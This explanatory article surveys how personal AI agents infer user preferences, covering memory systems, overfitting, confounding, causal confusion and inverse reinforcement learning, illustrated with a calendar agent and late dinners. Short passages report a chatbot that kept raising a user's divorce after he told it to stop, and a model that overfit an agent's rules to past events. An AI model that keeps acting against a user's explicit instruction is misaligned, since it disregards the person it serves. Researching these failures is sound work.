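The training probably makes the evidence field less reliable. In the main set of examples, the record for the relevant preference always used stock wording. If the preference was active, the record gave "user statement" as the evidence and "always" as the scope. The researchers checked the format of the training records but not whether their content was true. A writer trained this way might label a habit inferred from six dinners as a "user statement".

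Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on two benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about personalised answers, including cases where preferences change. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 delivery, in-store and travel tasks for 56 users, and the agent attempted each task four times. The comparison systems included one that retrieves past passages, one that keeps a summary rewritten by a language model, and three published memory systems (Mem0, A-MEM and MemListener). The table gives results with Qwen3.5 as the agent and also covers two simpler versions of HabitusMem.

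| Memory | Questions correct (%) | Average task score (%) | Tasks completed in all four attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Full history | 56.9 | 33.8 | 13.0 |
| Rewritten summary | 48.4 | 31.4 | 7.0 |
| A-MEM | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.0 |
| HabitusMem | 53.7 | 32.9 | 13.1 |
| HabitusMem without evidence, scope and status | 52.4 | 32.5 | 17.3 |
| Untrained writer that sees the request | 39.3 | 34.1 | 16.2 |

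HabitusMem beat the five comparison systems on the question benchmark and on average task score. On the question benchmark, the agent read a median of 515 tokens, compared with nearly 32,000 for the full history. However, HabitusMem's memory writer was trained on the question benchmark's training examples, which gives it an advantage over general-purpose systems such as Mem0. The tasks are a fairer test because the writer was not trained on them.

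The evidence that the extra fields help is modest. They added 1.3 percentage points on the questions with Qwen and 1.9 with a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The version without them completed more of the tasks in all four attempts with either agent. With Qwen, even the untrained writer did slightly better than HabitusMem, though with DeepSeek it scored well below HabitusMem on average. Showing the writer the current request helped far more on the questions than the extra fields did. When the researchers replaced every request with the same one about books on European history, accuracy with Qwen fell from 53.7% to 40.2%.

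In a set of small constructed tests, recording a condition or withdrawal in the fields sometimes helped but did not ensure that the model acted on it. In one test, a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the user was now alone. Qwen answered correctly in all ten cases with the full records and in seven with plain ones. DeepSeek answered only two correctly with the same kind of full records, although they included the condition. In another test, the user had withdrawn a preference. The writer marked the withdrawal in all ten memories, but Qwen respected it once and DeepSeek twice. An agent might therefore lengthen the dinner slot on a takeaway evening even if the dinner entry carries the note "not when ordering takeaway". Lu and colleagues have not yet tested HabitusMem on scheduling.

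### Remembering how decisions turned out

An agent could also remember its own decisions and their results, such as "reserved 40 minutes on Tuesday, dinner took 47". *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of memory helps agents that run for weeks. It replayed real news, market data and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards on a simulated clock and set agents eight tasks. Two of the tasks gave quick feedback on past decisions. One was to predict abrupt price moves on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and the other was to recommend new Reddit posts that would attract at least 50 comments within a day.

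After each simulated day, a separate process added a note to the agent's context listing the agent's past predictions, their outcomes, and totals such as the number of false alarms. The researchers compared agents with and without these notes, using two language models and three ways of deciding when the agent should wake up and act.

On the Reddit task, memory raised the average score in five of the six combinations, by as much as 16.5 points (from 38.7 to 55.2), and lowered it in one, from 43.3 to 37.0. On the market task, the score rose in three, fell in two and stayed the same in one. Each average comes from only three to six runs, and Reddit scores often varied by more than ten points between runs of the same set-up. Memory of outcomes probably helps on some tasks, but the test is too small to measure by how much. The test also used markets and strangers' posts rather than the habits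 of one user.

Some agents started with a poor strategy and kept it. On the Reddit task, agents that set their own sleep times usually picked an interval at the beginning and hardly changed it. One that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs with a six-hour interval scored 38. Running three copies of the agent and following whichever had done best so far improved the average in all six combinations. Jin and colleagues conclude that memory alone may not be enough to redirect an agent after a bad start. A calendar agent could do something similar by comparing several buffers on the same past dinners, provided that slot length doesn't affect how long the user takes to cook.

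The researchers also let a coding agent rewrite the market agent's program every three days based on its results. With a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the editor, the average score rose from 11.2 to 13.3, although the runs varied too much for this to be conclusive. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the score fell to 7.3. Luna had replaced the agent's judgement with fixed rules. A headline had to contain one of 45 listed terms and pass several other checks, unless it matched one of 47 exceptions copied from headlines that had preceded earlier price moves. These rules worked for the few events Luna had already seen but failed on later ones.

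## Overfitting: routines inferred from too few or unrepresentative occasions

The market agent's 45 headline terms are an example of overfitting. An agent that learns about one person is especially prone to overfitting because it has few occasions to learn from and many facts to compare them with.

### Twenty patterns and five evenings

Suppose the agent has records of five late dinners and checks 20 possible explanations, such as rain, a bad night's sleep or a meeting after four o'clock. None of them has anything to do with cooking, and each is as likely as not to be true on a given evening. The chance that one particular pattern holds on all five evenings is

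(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

Each of the 20 patterns has a 31/32 chance of failing at least once in five occasions. If the patterns are independent, the chance that all 20 fail at least once is (31/32)²⁰, or 0.53. The chance that at least one pattern holds on all five occasions is therefore 1 − 0.53, or 47%.

Almost half the time, the agent would find a meaningless rule that fit every occasion it had observed, such as "dinner runs late when it rains". If it also accepted rules with one exception, the chance would rise to 98%.

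An agent with access to someone's calendar, phone and email can check far more than 20 patterns. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no facts about each day make 435 pairs. If each fact is a coin flip, the two facts in about 14 of those pairs will match on all five days by chance. Statisticians normally correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of patterns grows. That correction is hard to apply to a language model that reads a log and picks out whatever stands out, because nobody knows how many patterns it has implicitly checked.

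More evenings make pure coincidence less likely. With 20 patterns, nine evenings bring the chance of a perfect false match below 4%. With 1,000 patterns it takes 15 evenings, since each doubling of the number of patterns requires only about one more evening. But the extra evenings help only if they vary in the ways that matter.

### The evenings when a child helped

Suppose the user's child helped with all six late dinners, and nobody recorded it. The child's help is a confounder, an unrecorded cause of a pattern that the agent attributes to something else. The agent attributes the delay to weekday cooking and reserves about 42 minutes. When the user cooks alone, dinner takes 30 minutes and the other 12 are unused.

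The buffer is also wrong for a new dish, because the six overruns came from familiar meals. A first attempt at a curry might take an hour with or without the child.

More evenings with the child would not correct either error. After 60 of them, the Bayesian formula used for the buffer would put the typical overrun at 9.9 minutes. The agent's uncertainty about that figure would fall from about 1.4 minutes to 0.4, but the figure would still be wrong for an evening alone. "Weekday dinners run late" and "dinners with the child run late" predict the same result on all of those evenings, so none of them is evidence for one explanation over the other.

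A single dinner cooked alone could be much more informative. Say it overruns by 1 minute, and overruns vary as before, with a variance of 12. The agent can compare how likely this result is if solo dinners typically overrun by 0 minutes and if they overrun by 10:

exp[((1 − 10)² − (1 − 0)²) / (2 × 12)] = exp(3.33), or about 28.

The result is 28 times as likely if solo dinners usually finish on time. The agent can use this evidence only if it has information about who cooked. Otherwise it will average the new dinner with the other six, and its estimate will drop from 9.3 minutes to 8.2. If the child helps half the time, the estimate will eventually settle near 5 minutes, which is too low for evenings when the child helps and too high for the rest.

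Varied evenings can show what makes dinner late, though no number of them will settle whether the user wants a longer slot.

### Causal confusion

A similar fault occurs in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's next action from what the expert could observe. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) points out that this training ignores cause and effect, so a model with more information can perform worse.

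The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on recordings that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well because the light and the braking coincide. But once the model is driving, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model never starts braking. If the recordings had left out the dashboard, the model would have had to learn when to brake from the road.

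A calendar agent could make the same kind of mistake as in the brake light example. Suppose the user moves the next entry whenever dinner runs late. The agent could learn to predict a long dinner from the moved entry. This rule would fit every late dinner on record, but it would be useless for planning because the user moves the entry only once dinner is already late.

De Haan and colleagues addressed this by learning a separate policy for each of several possible causal explanations, then choosing between them by letting the model act or by asking the expert. For the late dinners, the agent could reserve 30 minutes on an evening when the user cooks alone, or ask the user whether the child's help makes a difference.

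Two later papers, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), identify the hidden cause, or confounder, as the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. The child has the same role in the kitchen. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to reduce causal confusion, but a calendar agent has no comparable signal of what the user was paying attention to.

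The fault also occurs in preference-based reward learning, where people compare examples of behaviour and the model uses their choices to infer a reward function, a formula that scores how good any behaviour is. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien and colleagues, 2022) found that the inferred formula led to bad behaviour on three benchmark tasks. According to *Causal Machine Learning*, this happened even with large numbers of comparisons. The model could learn from fewer examples when people designed demonstrations to be instructive, but every method of collecting preferences that Tien and colleagues tried was prone to the fault.

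*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program can learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and it will score just as well until someone moves the coin. Similarly, if a user accepts the longer slot every time the child helps, the agent gets no evidence against its weekday rule.

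### How far a few examples go

Some habits are regular enough to learn from very few occasions. Chen (2023), in *Learning Task Preferences from Real-World Data*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how consistently people prepare food. Seventeen people aged 19 to 82 each made five salads and five peanut butter and jelly sandwiches in a study kitchen. Chen asked them to work as they would at home, labelled each step in the videos, and used a program to group the salads by the order of the steps, which produced five groups. In one group, people prepared the vegetables and then the dressing, while in another they worked on both in parallel.

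Ten of the 17 people made all five salads in the same way. Five were mostly consistent, and two switched between three groups.

Chen's results for each person show how well an agent could have predicted salads after seeing only a few. If it had assumed that everyone would repeat their first salad, it would have predicted 48 of the 68 later ones correctly (71%). If it had formed a rule only for people whose first two salads matched, it would have covered 12 people and predicted 31 of their 36 remaining salads correctly (86%). If it had required the first three to match, it would have covered ten people and predicted all 20 of their remaining salads correctly.

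But these salads resemble the six evenings with the child, because each person made all of them in one session, in the same kitchen and with the same ingredients. Chen acknowledges that the set-up and the repetition may have changed how people worked, and suggests observing them at home over days or weeks. For two people, only the first salad was made differently from the rest, perhaps because they were getting used to the kitchen. An agent that had learned from that salad alone would have stored a habit they didn't have.

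Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models infer and apply preferences when the surroundings change, in *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*. They simulated household tasks in 50 scenes and defined 290 preferences. Some were about how to do a task, such as whether to store food in a cabinet or on a table, and others were about the order of tasks. In each of 5,000 test cases, a model saw demonstrations of a preference, typically three, in different rooms or with different objects. It then had to identify the preference and follow it in planning a new task.

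GPT-4, which received the actions as text, identified 86% of the preferences about how to do a task and 68% of those about order. GPT-4V, which watched video, identified 48% and 38%. Given only the test sequence, without the demonstrations, GPT-4 still identified 74% of the preferences about how to do a task but only 9% of those about order. A single sequence often shows where someone stores food, but not whether they chose the order of the tasks deliberately. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well score higher, but they would face the same difficulty with a single sequence.

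The researchers also tested the models in the same room, and with the same objects, as in the demonstrations. The three language models that took video as input did better there in five of six comparisons, by about 2 to 9 percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models often tied a preference to visual details of the room. GPT-4's accuracy with text hardly changed, but the researchers had already reduced its input to a list of actions. This removed most of the details it could have tied to a preference, and nobody does this for an agent that reads a real user's log.

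The simulation was also easier than a real home because scripted planners carried out each preference, so the models never had to deal with a user who was tired or had run out of an ingredient. Even so, while accuracy generally rose from one demonstration to five, GPT-4 sometimes identified preferences less accurately with five.

### From single cases to general rules

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that an agent would plan poorly if it tried to avoid overfitting by copying past occasions without generalising from them. The researchers counted the changes needed to turn a model's plan into the correct one. GPT-4's plans needed 20.0 changes on average when it worked directly from the demonstrations, 9.3 when it first named the preference, and 6.2 when it was given the true preference.

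*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that writes such rules for a real user. Coco watches the screen and decides when to offer help. It records a mistake when the user dismisses an offer or asks for help while it is silent. A language model reviews these mistakes in batches of eight and proposes up to two rules for each. Its instructions require the rules to describe the user's preferences without referring to the individual case. A second step adds, rewrites or deletes rules, keeping at most 50.

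For contrast, the model also receives up to two correct decisions from around the same time as the mistakes. However, the instructions set no minimum number of cases for a rule, so the model could make a general claim about the user from one dismissed offer.

One of the researchers used Coco for a week and examined what it had learned. By day 2, it treated a "TODO" on the screen as a sign that help would be welcome. By day 5, it offered help when the user was filling in a TODO but not when they were only scrolling through the document. By day 7, it had also learned that the user wanted help writing new content but not adding content they had already checked. The early rule was too broad, and later feedback could narrow it because the week included occasions when the user saw a TODO and did not want help.

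For the user study, Shao and colleagues added a step that condenses the detailed rules into a short list of general preferences, each linked to examples, so that users can read them. They did not test this step separately, and the closest evidence comes from their benchmark of 108 computer sessions and four simulated users. The rules came from the earlier part of each user's record, and the test used the later part. With the small model Qwen-3.5-9B, the average F1 score was 0.19 before learning. It rose to only 0.21 with a short profile derived from the same training data, but to 0.48 with Coco's situation-specific rules. The short profile came from another method, so this doesn't show that Coco's summaries would do as badly, but it suggests that condensing can lose a lot of useful information.

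The benefit also depended on how often the simulated user wanted help:

| Simulated user | Training moments when help was wanted | F1 before learning | F1 with Coco's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates whole sub-tasks | 390 of 509 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Hands over repetitive work | 202 of 521 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Prefers drafts to edit | 60 of 589 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Wants guidance when stuck | 37 of 660 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

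Coco learned little about the two users who seldom wanted help, perhaps because it had few examples of when they did. An agent that offered help at every moment would average 0.44 on this test, close to Coco's 0.48. But it would be wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 22% for Coco, so Coco's rules did capture something about the users.

Ten people then used Coco on their own computers for a week. A similar score, based on their ratings, dismissals and requests, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of them found none of the suggestions they received on the first day helpful, but all six received helpful ones later. The study had no comparison group using a version that didn't learn, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to Coco. A week is also too short to tell a routine from a temporary project, and Shao and colleagues warn that an agent like this may overfit to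 passing behaviour.

### Remedies

An agent can form a rule on some evenings and test it on others it has held out. This works well against coincidences. A meaningless pattern that has held for five evenings has only a one-in-eight chance of holding for three more, so the chance that at least one of the 20 patterns passes both stages falls from 47% to about 8%. But if the child also helped on the held-out evenings, the weekday rule will still pass. To expose the confounder, the agent would have to hold out a different kind of evening, and the six dinners don't include one.

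Other users' records could supply the missing variety. Some households will have cooked both with and without a child, and their data could show how much difference a child makes. But pooled data mostly describes typical users. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of standard preference training, which fits a single model to everyone's feedback and so neglects minority views.

In Chen's salad study, a single model trained on everyone predicted the next step correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 94.9% for a system with a separate model for each group. Chen left a person-by-person evaluation to future work, so the higher figure may not apply to new users.

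Groups can also fail people with unusual habits. One of Chen's five groups, for salads without cheese or dressing, consisted entirely of one participant's five salads, so the system had a model for this person only because their own salads were in the data. A newcomer with an equally rare habit would be put in a group that didn't fit, which could be worse than using the pooled model. On simulated salads, models trained on a single group were right only 44% to 57% of the time, compared with 72% for the pooled model, presumably because the single-group models also had to predict the other groups' salads.

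Pooled estimates of cooking time would be least accurate, especially at the start, for people far from the average, such as someone whose arthritis makes chopping slow.

Recording the circumstances of each dinner would account for the child's effect more directly. Context helped in Shao and colleagues' benchmark, where removing the accumulated record of the user's activity lowered the F1 score from 0.48 to 0.39 with Qwen-3.5-9B, and by 0.02 to 0.04 with two other models.

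But every extra circumstance recorded can match by chance. Ten yes-or-no facts about an evening define 1,024 possible kinds of evening, and six dinners can cover at most six of them. De Haan and colleagues' result also implies that some facts do more harm than good. It therefore makes sense to record facts that plausibly affect cooking time, such as who is cooking and whether the dish is new, and to leave out consequences of a late dinner, such as the moved calendar entry.

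The agent can also limit a rule to the conditions in which it observed the pattern. It would then add the buffer only for familiar weekday dinners with the child and otherwise keep the user's own 30 minutes. However, it would not help with a new dish, even though that dinner may well run late.

The agent also has to decide which conditions matter. The six dinners may all have taken place in March, on the same stove and before eight o'clock, and a rule with all those conditions would hardly ever apply again. The records can't show which conditions to drop. A language model can use general knowledge to choose, since its training data probably includes text saying that children slow down cooking and none suggesting that March does. Even a well-chosen condition is useful only if the agent knows, when it plans the evening, whether the child will be helping, and calendars rarely record that.

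## What behaviour does not reveal about what a user wants

Even if the calendar recorded who was cooking and the agent could predict every dinner to the minute, the agent would still have to decide whether to lengthen the slot. Dinner can run late for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Why dinner runs late | What would help | Effect of a 40-minute slot |
|---|---|---|
| The user enjoys cooking slowly | Protecting the time | Helps, though the user might like a full hour |
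| The user misjudges how long recipes take | A realistic plan or a quicker recipe | Helps if the user would rather have more time than a simpler meal |
| The stove is weak | A repair, or heating the water earlier | Works around the fault |
| The user waits for a partner to get home | Starting later | Leaves the user waiting in the kitchen |

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and is meant to learn their preferences and restock to match. The maker sells the pantry like any other appliance, so the maker has no obvious motive to push snacks. Even so, the pantry might correctly predict that its owner will finish a bag of crisps, and that prediction would not show whether the owner wants another bag in the house. *The Inversion Problem* describes this as predicting one thing while hoping for another. A recommender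 system predicts clicks when its builders hope to find preferences, and a program that automates a radiologist's work predicts quick diagnoses when its builders hope to capture considered ones.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program that only has to imitate someone can work well with a wrong account of their motives. But an agent that rearranges the user's evening needs to get those motives right.

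### Eight takeaways in ten evenings

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. It needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one assumes that they tend to pick better options but sometimes slip. The probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available options.

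The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach always choosing the best option. Researchers call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality.

Say the user ordered takeaway on eight of the last ten evenings and cooked on two. With β set to 1, the odds of takeaway against cooking are the exponential of the difference in value, so the agent estimates

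value of takeaway − value of cooking = log(8/2) = log 4, or about 1.39.

It concludes that the user prefers takeaway, and it might stop reserving time to cook.

But suppose the oven was broken on seven of those evenings and the user could not cook. With only one option available, the model gives takeaway a probability of 1 however much or little the user likes it, so those evenings are no evidence of a preference. That leaves three free choices, one takeaway and two home-cooked meals:

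log(1/2), or about −0.69.

The user now seems to prefer cooking, but there is almost no evidence either way. Someone with no preference would cook on at least two of three evenings half the time. They would order takeaway on at least eight of ten free evenings only about 5% of the time, which is why the earlier evidence for takeaway looked good.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging stands out, and never notices a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both bags infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

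The researchers also simulated the error on small grid maps, where a person chose a route and a robot inferred from it what the person valued. In the typical run, the error did not affect how well the robot then acted. The worst losses came when the robot treated the best route as available to the person when it was not, and also left out routes that were available. In extreme cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person valued.

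Freedman and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the errors a robot makes by misjudging a person's options cancel out on average. The person must choose the same thing whichever set of options they have, and the robot must be as likely to assume too many options as too few. An agent that reads order histories probably doesn't meet the second condition, because the histories show what people bought but seldom what they were unable to do.

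### Telling wants from mistakes

The takeaway estimate also depends on β, because the record determines only the product of β and the difference in value. If β is 2, the same eight takeaways in ten imply a difference of 0.69, half as large. If β is −1, they imply −1.39, which describes a user who prefers cooking but usually orders takeaway. Hardly anyone behaves like that, but the data from ten evenings can't rule it out, so the designer assumes in advance that β is positive.

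Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An agent observes only the behaviour. They assume it can already predict this behaviour perfectly, so further observation would teach it nothing.

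Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. For example, a user who cooks every night could hate cooking but have a planner that makes them cook anyway.

The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and three absurd ones contain hardly anything more:

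- The user values nothing and acts by rote.
- The user values doing exactly what they do, and always does it.
- The user dislikes doing exactly what they do, and always picks what they dislike most.

If the agent takes the correct explanation and reverses both the user's values and the way the planner responds to them, the two changes cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is only slightly longer, so preferring simpler explanations does little to rule it out, but an agent that acted on it would pursue the opposite of what the user wants.

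Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People disagree about which choices are irrational, and one person may change their mind.

This part of the argument is weaker and is presented as a conjecture. If a person's behaviour is complicated enough, even the shortest explanation of it can be long, and the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might well work through the person's real wants and mistakes. Even then, simplicity would favour the sensible explanation over its inverted version by so little that the choice of programming language could decide which is shorter.

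The agent therefore needs beliefs about what people tend to want, or about what counts as a mistake, that it cannot get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share many of them, because they often agree about each other's motives. A language model has presumably learned many of them from text, so it is unlikely to conclude that its user hates everything they do. These assumptions help less with the late dinners, because all four explanations in the table are ordinary.

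In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for assumptions that would be enough to infer what people want from their behaviour. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but the noisy-rationality model can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

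Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the agent already knows the person's goal in some tasks. In the dinner example, the agent might know the goal on evenings when the user has to catch a train at eight. If the food is late on those evenings too, the user is probably misjudging time, and the agent can assume that they do the same on other evenings. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people may have different biases in different tasks, so a user's record of missed trains would be less useful than a record of meals.

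In their tests with simulated people on grid maps, learning how a person planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, they had to represent the person's planning with a neural network, and its inaccuracy worsened the results far more than the learning improved them. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about common biases.

A user's bias can help an agent infer what they want, if the agent understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing a path near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole wherever the larger reward is, so the agent can't infer their goal from their path. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, a user who starts a curry half an hour before a call has shown that they want curry, whereas a more careful user might make toast whatever they felt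 like eating.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader assumption called resource rationality, which holds that people reason about as well as their limited time and attention allow. Under this assumption, habits make sense because they save the effort of planning. A user who has copied the same 30-minute slot every week for a year may never have reconsidered it, so an agent that assumed resource rationality would treat the slot as weak evidence of what they want. It would give more weight to a choice the user had thought about at length.

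Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the impossibility result. If so, it does so by supplying a normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice.

No model of a person's mistakes will be completely accurate, so it matters how much inaccuracy the agent can tolerate. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of someone's biases led to large errors about what that person wanted, and a more accurate model reduced those errors. Even partial knowledge of a user's biases can therefore help an agent infer what the user wants.

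### Impulses and plans

People want different things at different times, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that a user has one set of wants and pursues them with more or less skill. In a standard example from psychology, used by Shah and colleagues, most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day arrives, some take the $100. Similarly, a user might plan on Sunday to cook on Tuesday, then order a pizza on Tuesday evening.

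This preference reversal can't happen if each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value to someone by the same proportion, which is called exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that for people who discount in other ways, inverse reinforcement learning cannot infer enough from their behaviour to identify the best course of action for them.

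In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the conflict between impulses and considered wishes. They compare an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping the host will take them away. A host who always refills the bowl out of kindness could make things worse.

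In their model, a user goes through a series of posts or videos. The user's considered self wants to continue after each item with probability q, and gets nothing from any item after it has had enough. The impulsive self wants one more item with probability p, and whenever it does, the user continues. Let v be the average value of an item to the considered self, and W the value of doing something else with the time. The average session then has

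1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items,

and its net benefit to the considered self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the part they continued on impulse. With v = 2 and W = 1, the table shows two ways average sessions could grow from five items to eight.

| | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
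| At first | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Items that hold the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Items that are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

A platform that measured only session length would see the same improvement in both cases, although the user gains in one and loses in the other. If the platform continued in the harmful direction, sessions would grow to ten items, at which point the user's net benefit would be zero. Any further increase would make the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

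The model is theoretical, and it makes another normative assumption, that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. This is plausible for potato chips. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat every impulse as harmful, since some things are both tempting and good for the user. The platform in their model is also meant to benefit its users, and harms them only by misreading their behaviour. An agent designed to help its user could make the same mistake by suggesting takeaway because the user often orders it.

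*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that signals such as clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially when these signals are plentiful. Moving a calendar entry probably takes more thought than a click, but ordering a pizza after a long day may not.

Unlike the party host, a calendar agent also has a record of what the user planned. The user may have deliberately set aside only 30 minutes for dinner, and may have finished late because they looked at their phone between steps. An agent that changed the slot to 40 minutes would then be giving the lapse priority over the plan. But if the user underestimated how long dinner takes, the longer slot would correct the mistake. Both cases would produce the same planned and actual times.

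### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right thing for an agent to look for. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct these rankings from reasons and values, and an agent that doesn't know the reasons will struggle to predict what the user would want in a new situation.

Two users might both prefer a 40-minute slot for dinner, one because they enjoy cooking and the other because their partner gets home late. When that partner is away, only the first user still wants 40 minutes. An agent that had stored only "prefers 40 minutes for dinner" would schedule 40 minutes for both.

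To represent the reasons behind a decision, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling it in three stages. The person judges the options by several separate standards, weighs these judgements against each other where possible, and then acts. The researchers doubt that an agent could learn the standards from decisions alone, but suggest that language models could help because they have learned from text roughly how people use words such as "helpful".

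The second stage may not produce a ranking. A user might value both a relaxed hour in the kitchen and a free evening without having decided between them. The agent then has no preference to discover, and it makes the decision for them when it lengthens the slot. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences form partly through interaction with the system, so the user may come to want the longer slot because the agent provided it.

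Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow a standard for good assistants, agreed on by the people the assistant affects, rather than simply try to satisfy its user's preferences. A human assistant who noticed the late dinners would probably consider why they were happening before changing anything, and might just ask. But the paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the proposal. Two good human assistants could also disagree about the dinners, so the standard would need much more detail before an agent could apply it.

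### Whose habit it is

Woodward warned of a similar error, in which Gemini infers from a parent's photos of their son's golf that the parent loves the game. The photos record real choices, but the parent was choosing to be with the son rather than somewhere else, and golf was incidental.

Woodward's remedy is for the user to tell Gemini "I don't like golf". That corrects the false entry but doesn't explain why the user has the photos. An agent that stored only the correction might omit the son's next tournament from its suggestions, which could be worse for this user than an unwanted ad for golf clubs.

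An agent can also attribute evidence to the wrong person. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot about a child's ADHD symptoms. When the parent asks for productivity advice weeks later, the chatbot tailors its answer to attention difficulties that it attributes to the parent. In another example, one person uses a shared account to polish a résumé, and the chatbot later suggests job-search steps to someone else on the account.

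Like the golf photos, these examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how common such errors are. But under the choice model, sharing an account could hide each person's preference. Suppose two people use an account equally often, and one orders takeaway on nine evenings in ten while the other does so on one in ten. Estimated separately, their preferences for takeaway would be 2.2 and −2.2. Together they would order takeaway half the time, so an agent that treated them as a single user would infer no preference.

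The article also reports a real case in which the agent attributed a true fact to the right person. Mike Taylor, a technology consultant in New Jersey, had once mentioned to a chatbot that he was a British expat. It later recommended a local bar for a "proper pint". Taylor had moved to the United States partly for its dive bars and didn't want a British one. The chatbot had apparently inferred his tastes from his nationality, using an assumption about expats in general.

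Defaults can also build in assumptions about a household. One default treats each account as one person, which fails for the couple who share an account. Another treats one member's view of the family as enough to plan for everyone. Gemini's suggestions for Woodward's family holiday drew on his own Gmail and Photos. He was happy with the result, but a relative who seldom emails him or appears in his pictures would have less influence on the holiday.

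This problem existed before chatbots. The Calendar Apprentice learned from a faculty member's calendar that a secretary managed. Some of what it learned may therefore have been the secretary's habits rather than the faculty member's, and no one could tell which from the calendar alone. There seem to be no documented cases yet of a 2026 consumer agent with a default that assumed the wrong working hours or put one household member's time ahead of another's.

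## Applying a learned preference where it does not belong

An agent can apply an accurate fact about its user to a task where it isn't relevant. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, used chatbots to plan meals and manage his schedule. When he and his wife separated, he told the chatbot about it so that it would leave her out of a trip he was planning. Hindustan Times reports that when he next asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin. It brought up the divorce again when he complained about a frustrating day at work. He told it to stop, but it "wouldn't let go of it". Dupré identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*

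The chatbot's entry about Del Rosario's separation was accurate and necessary for planning the trip, but it lacked a limit on where it applied. If he had deleted the entry, the next itinerary might have included his wife again.

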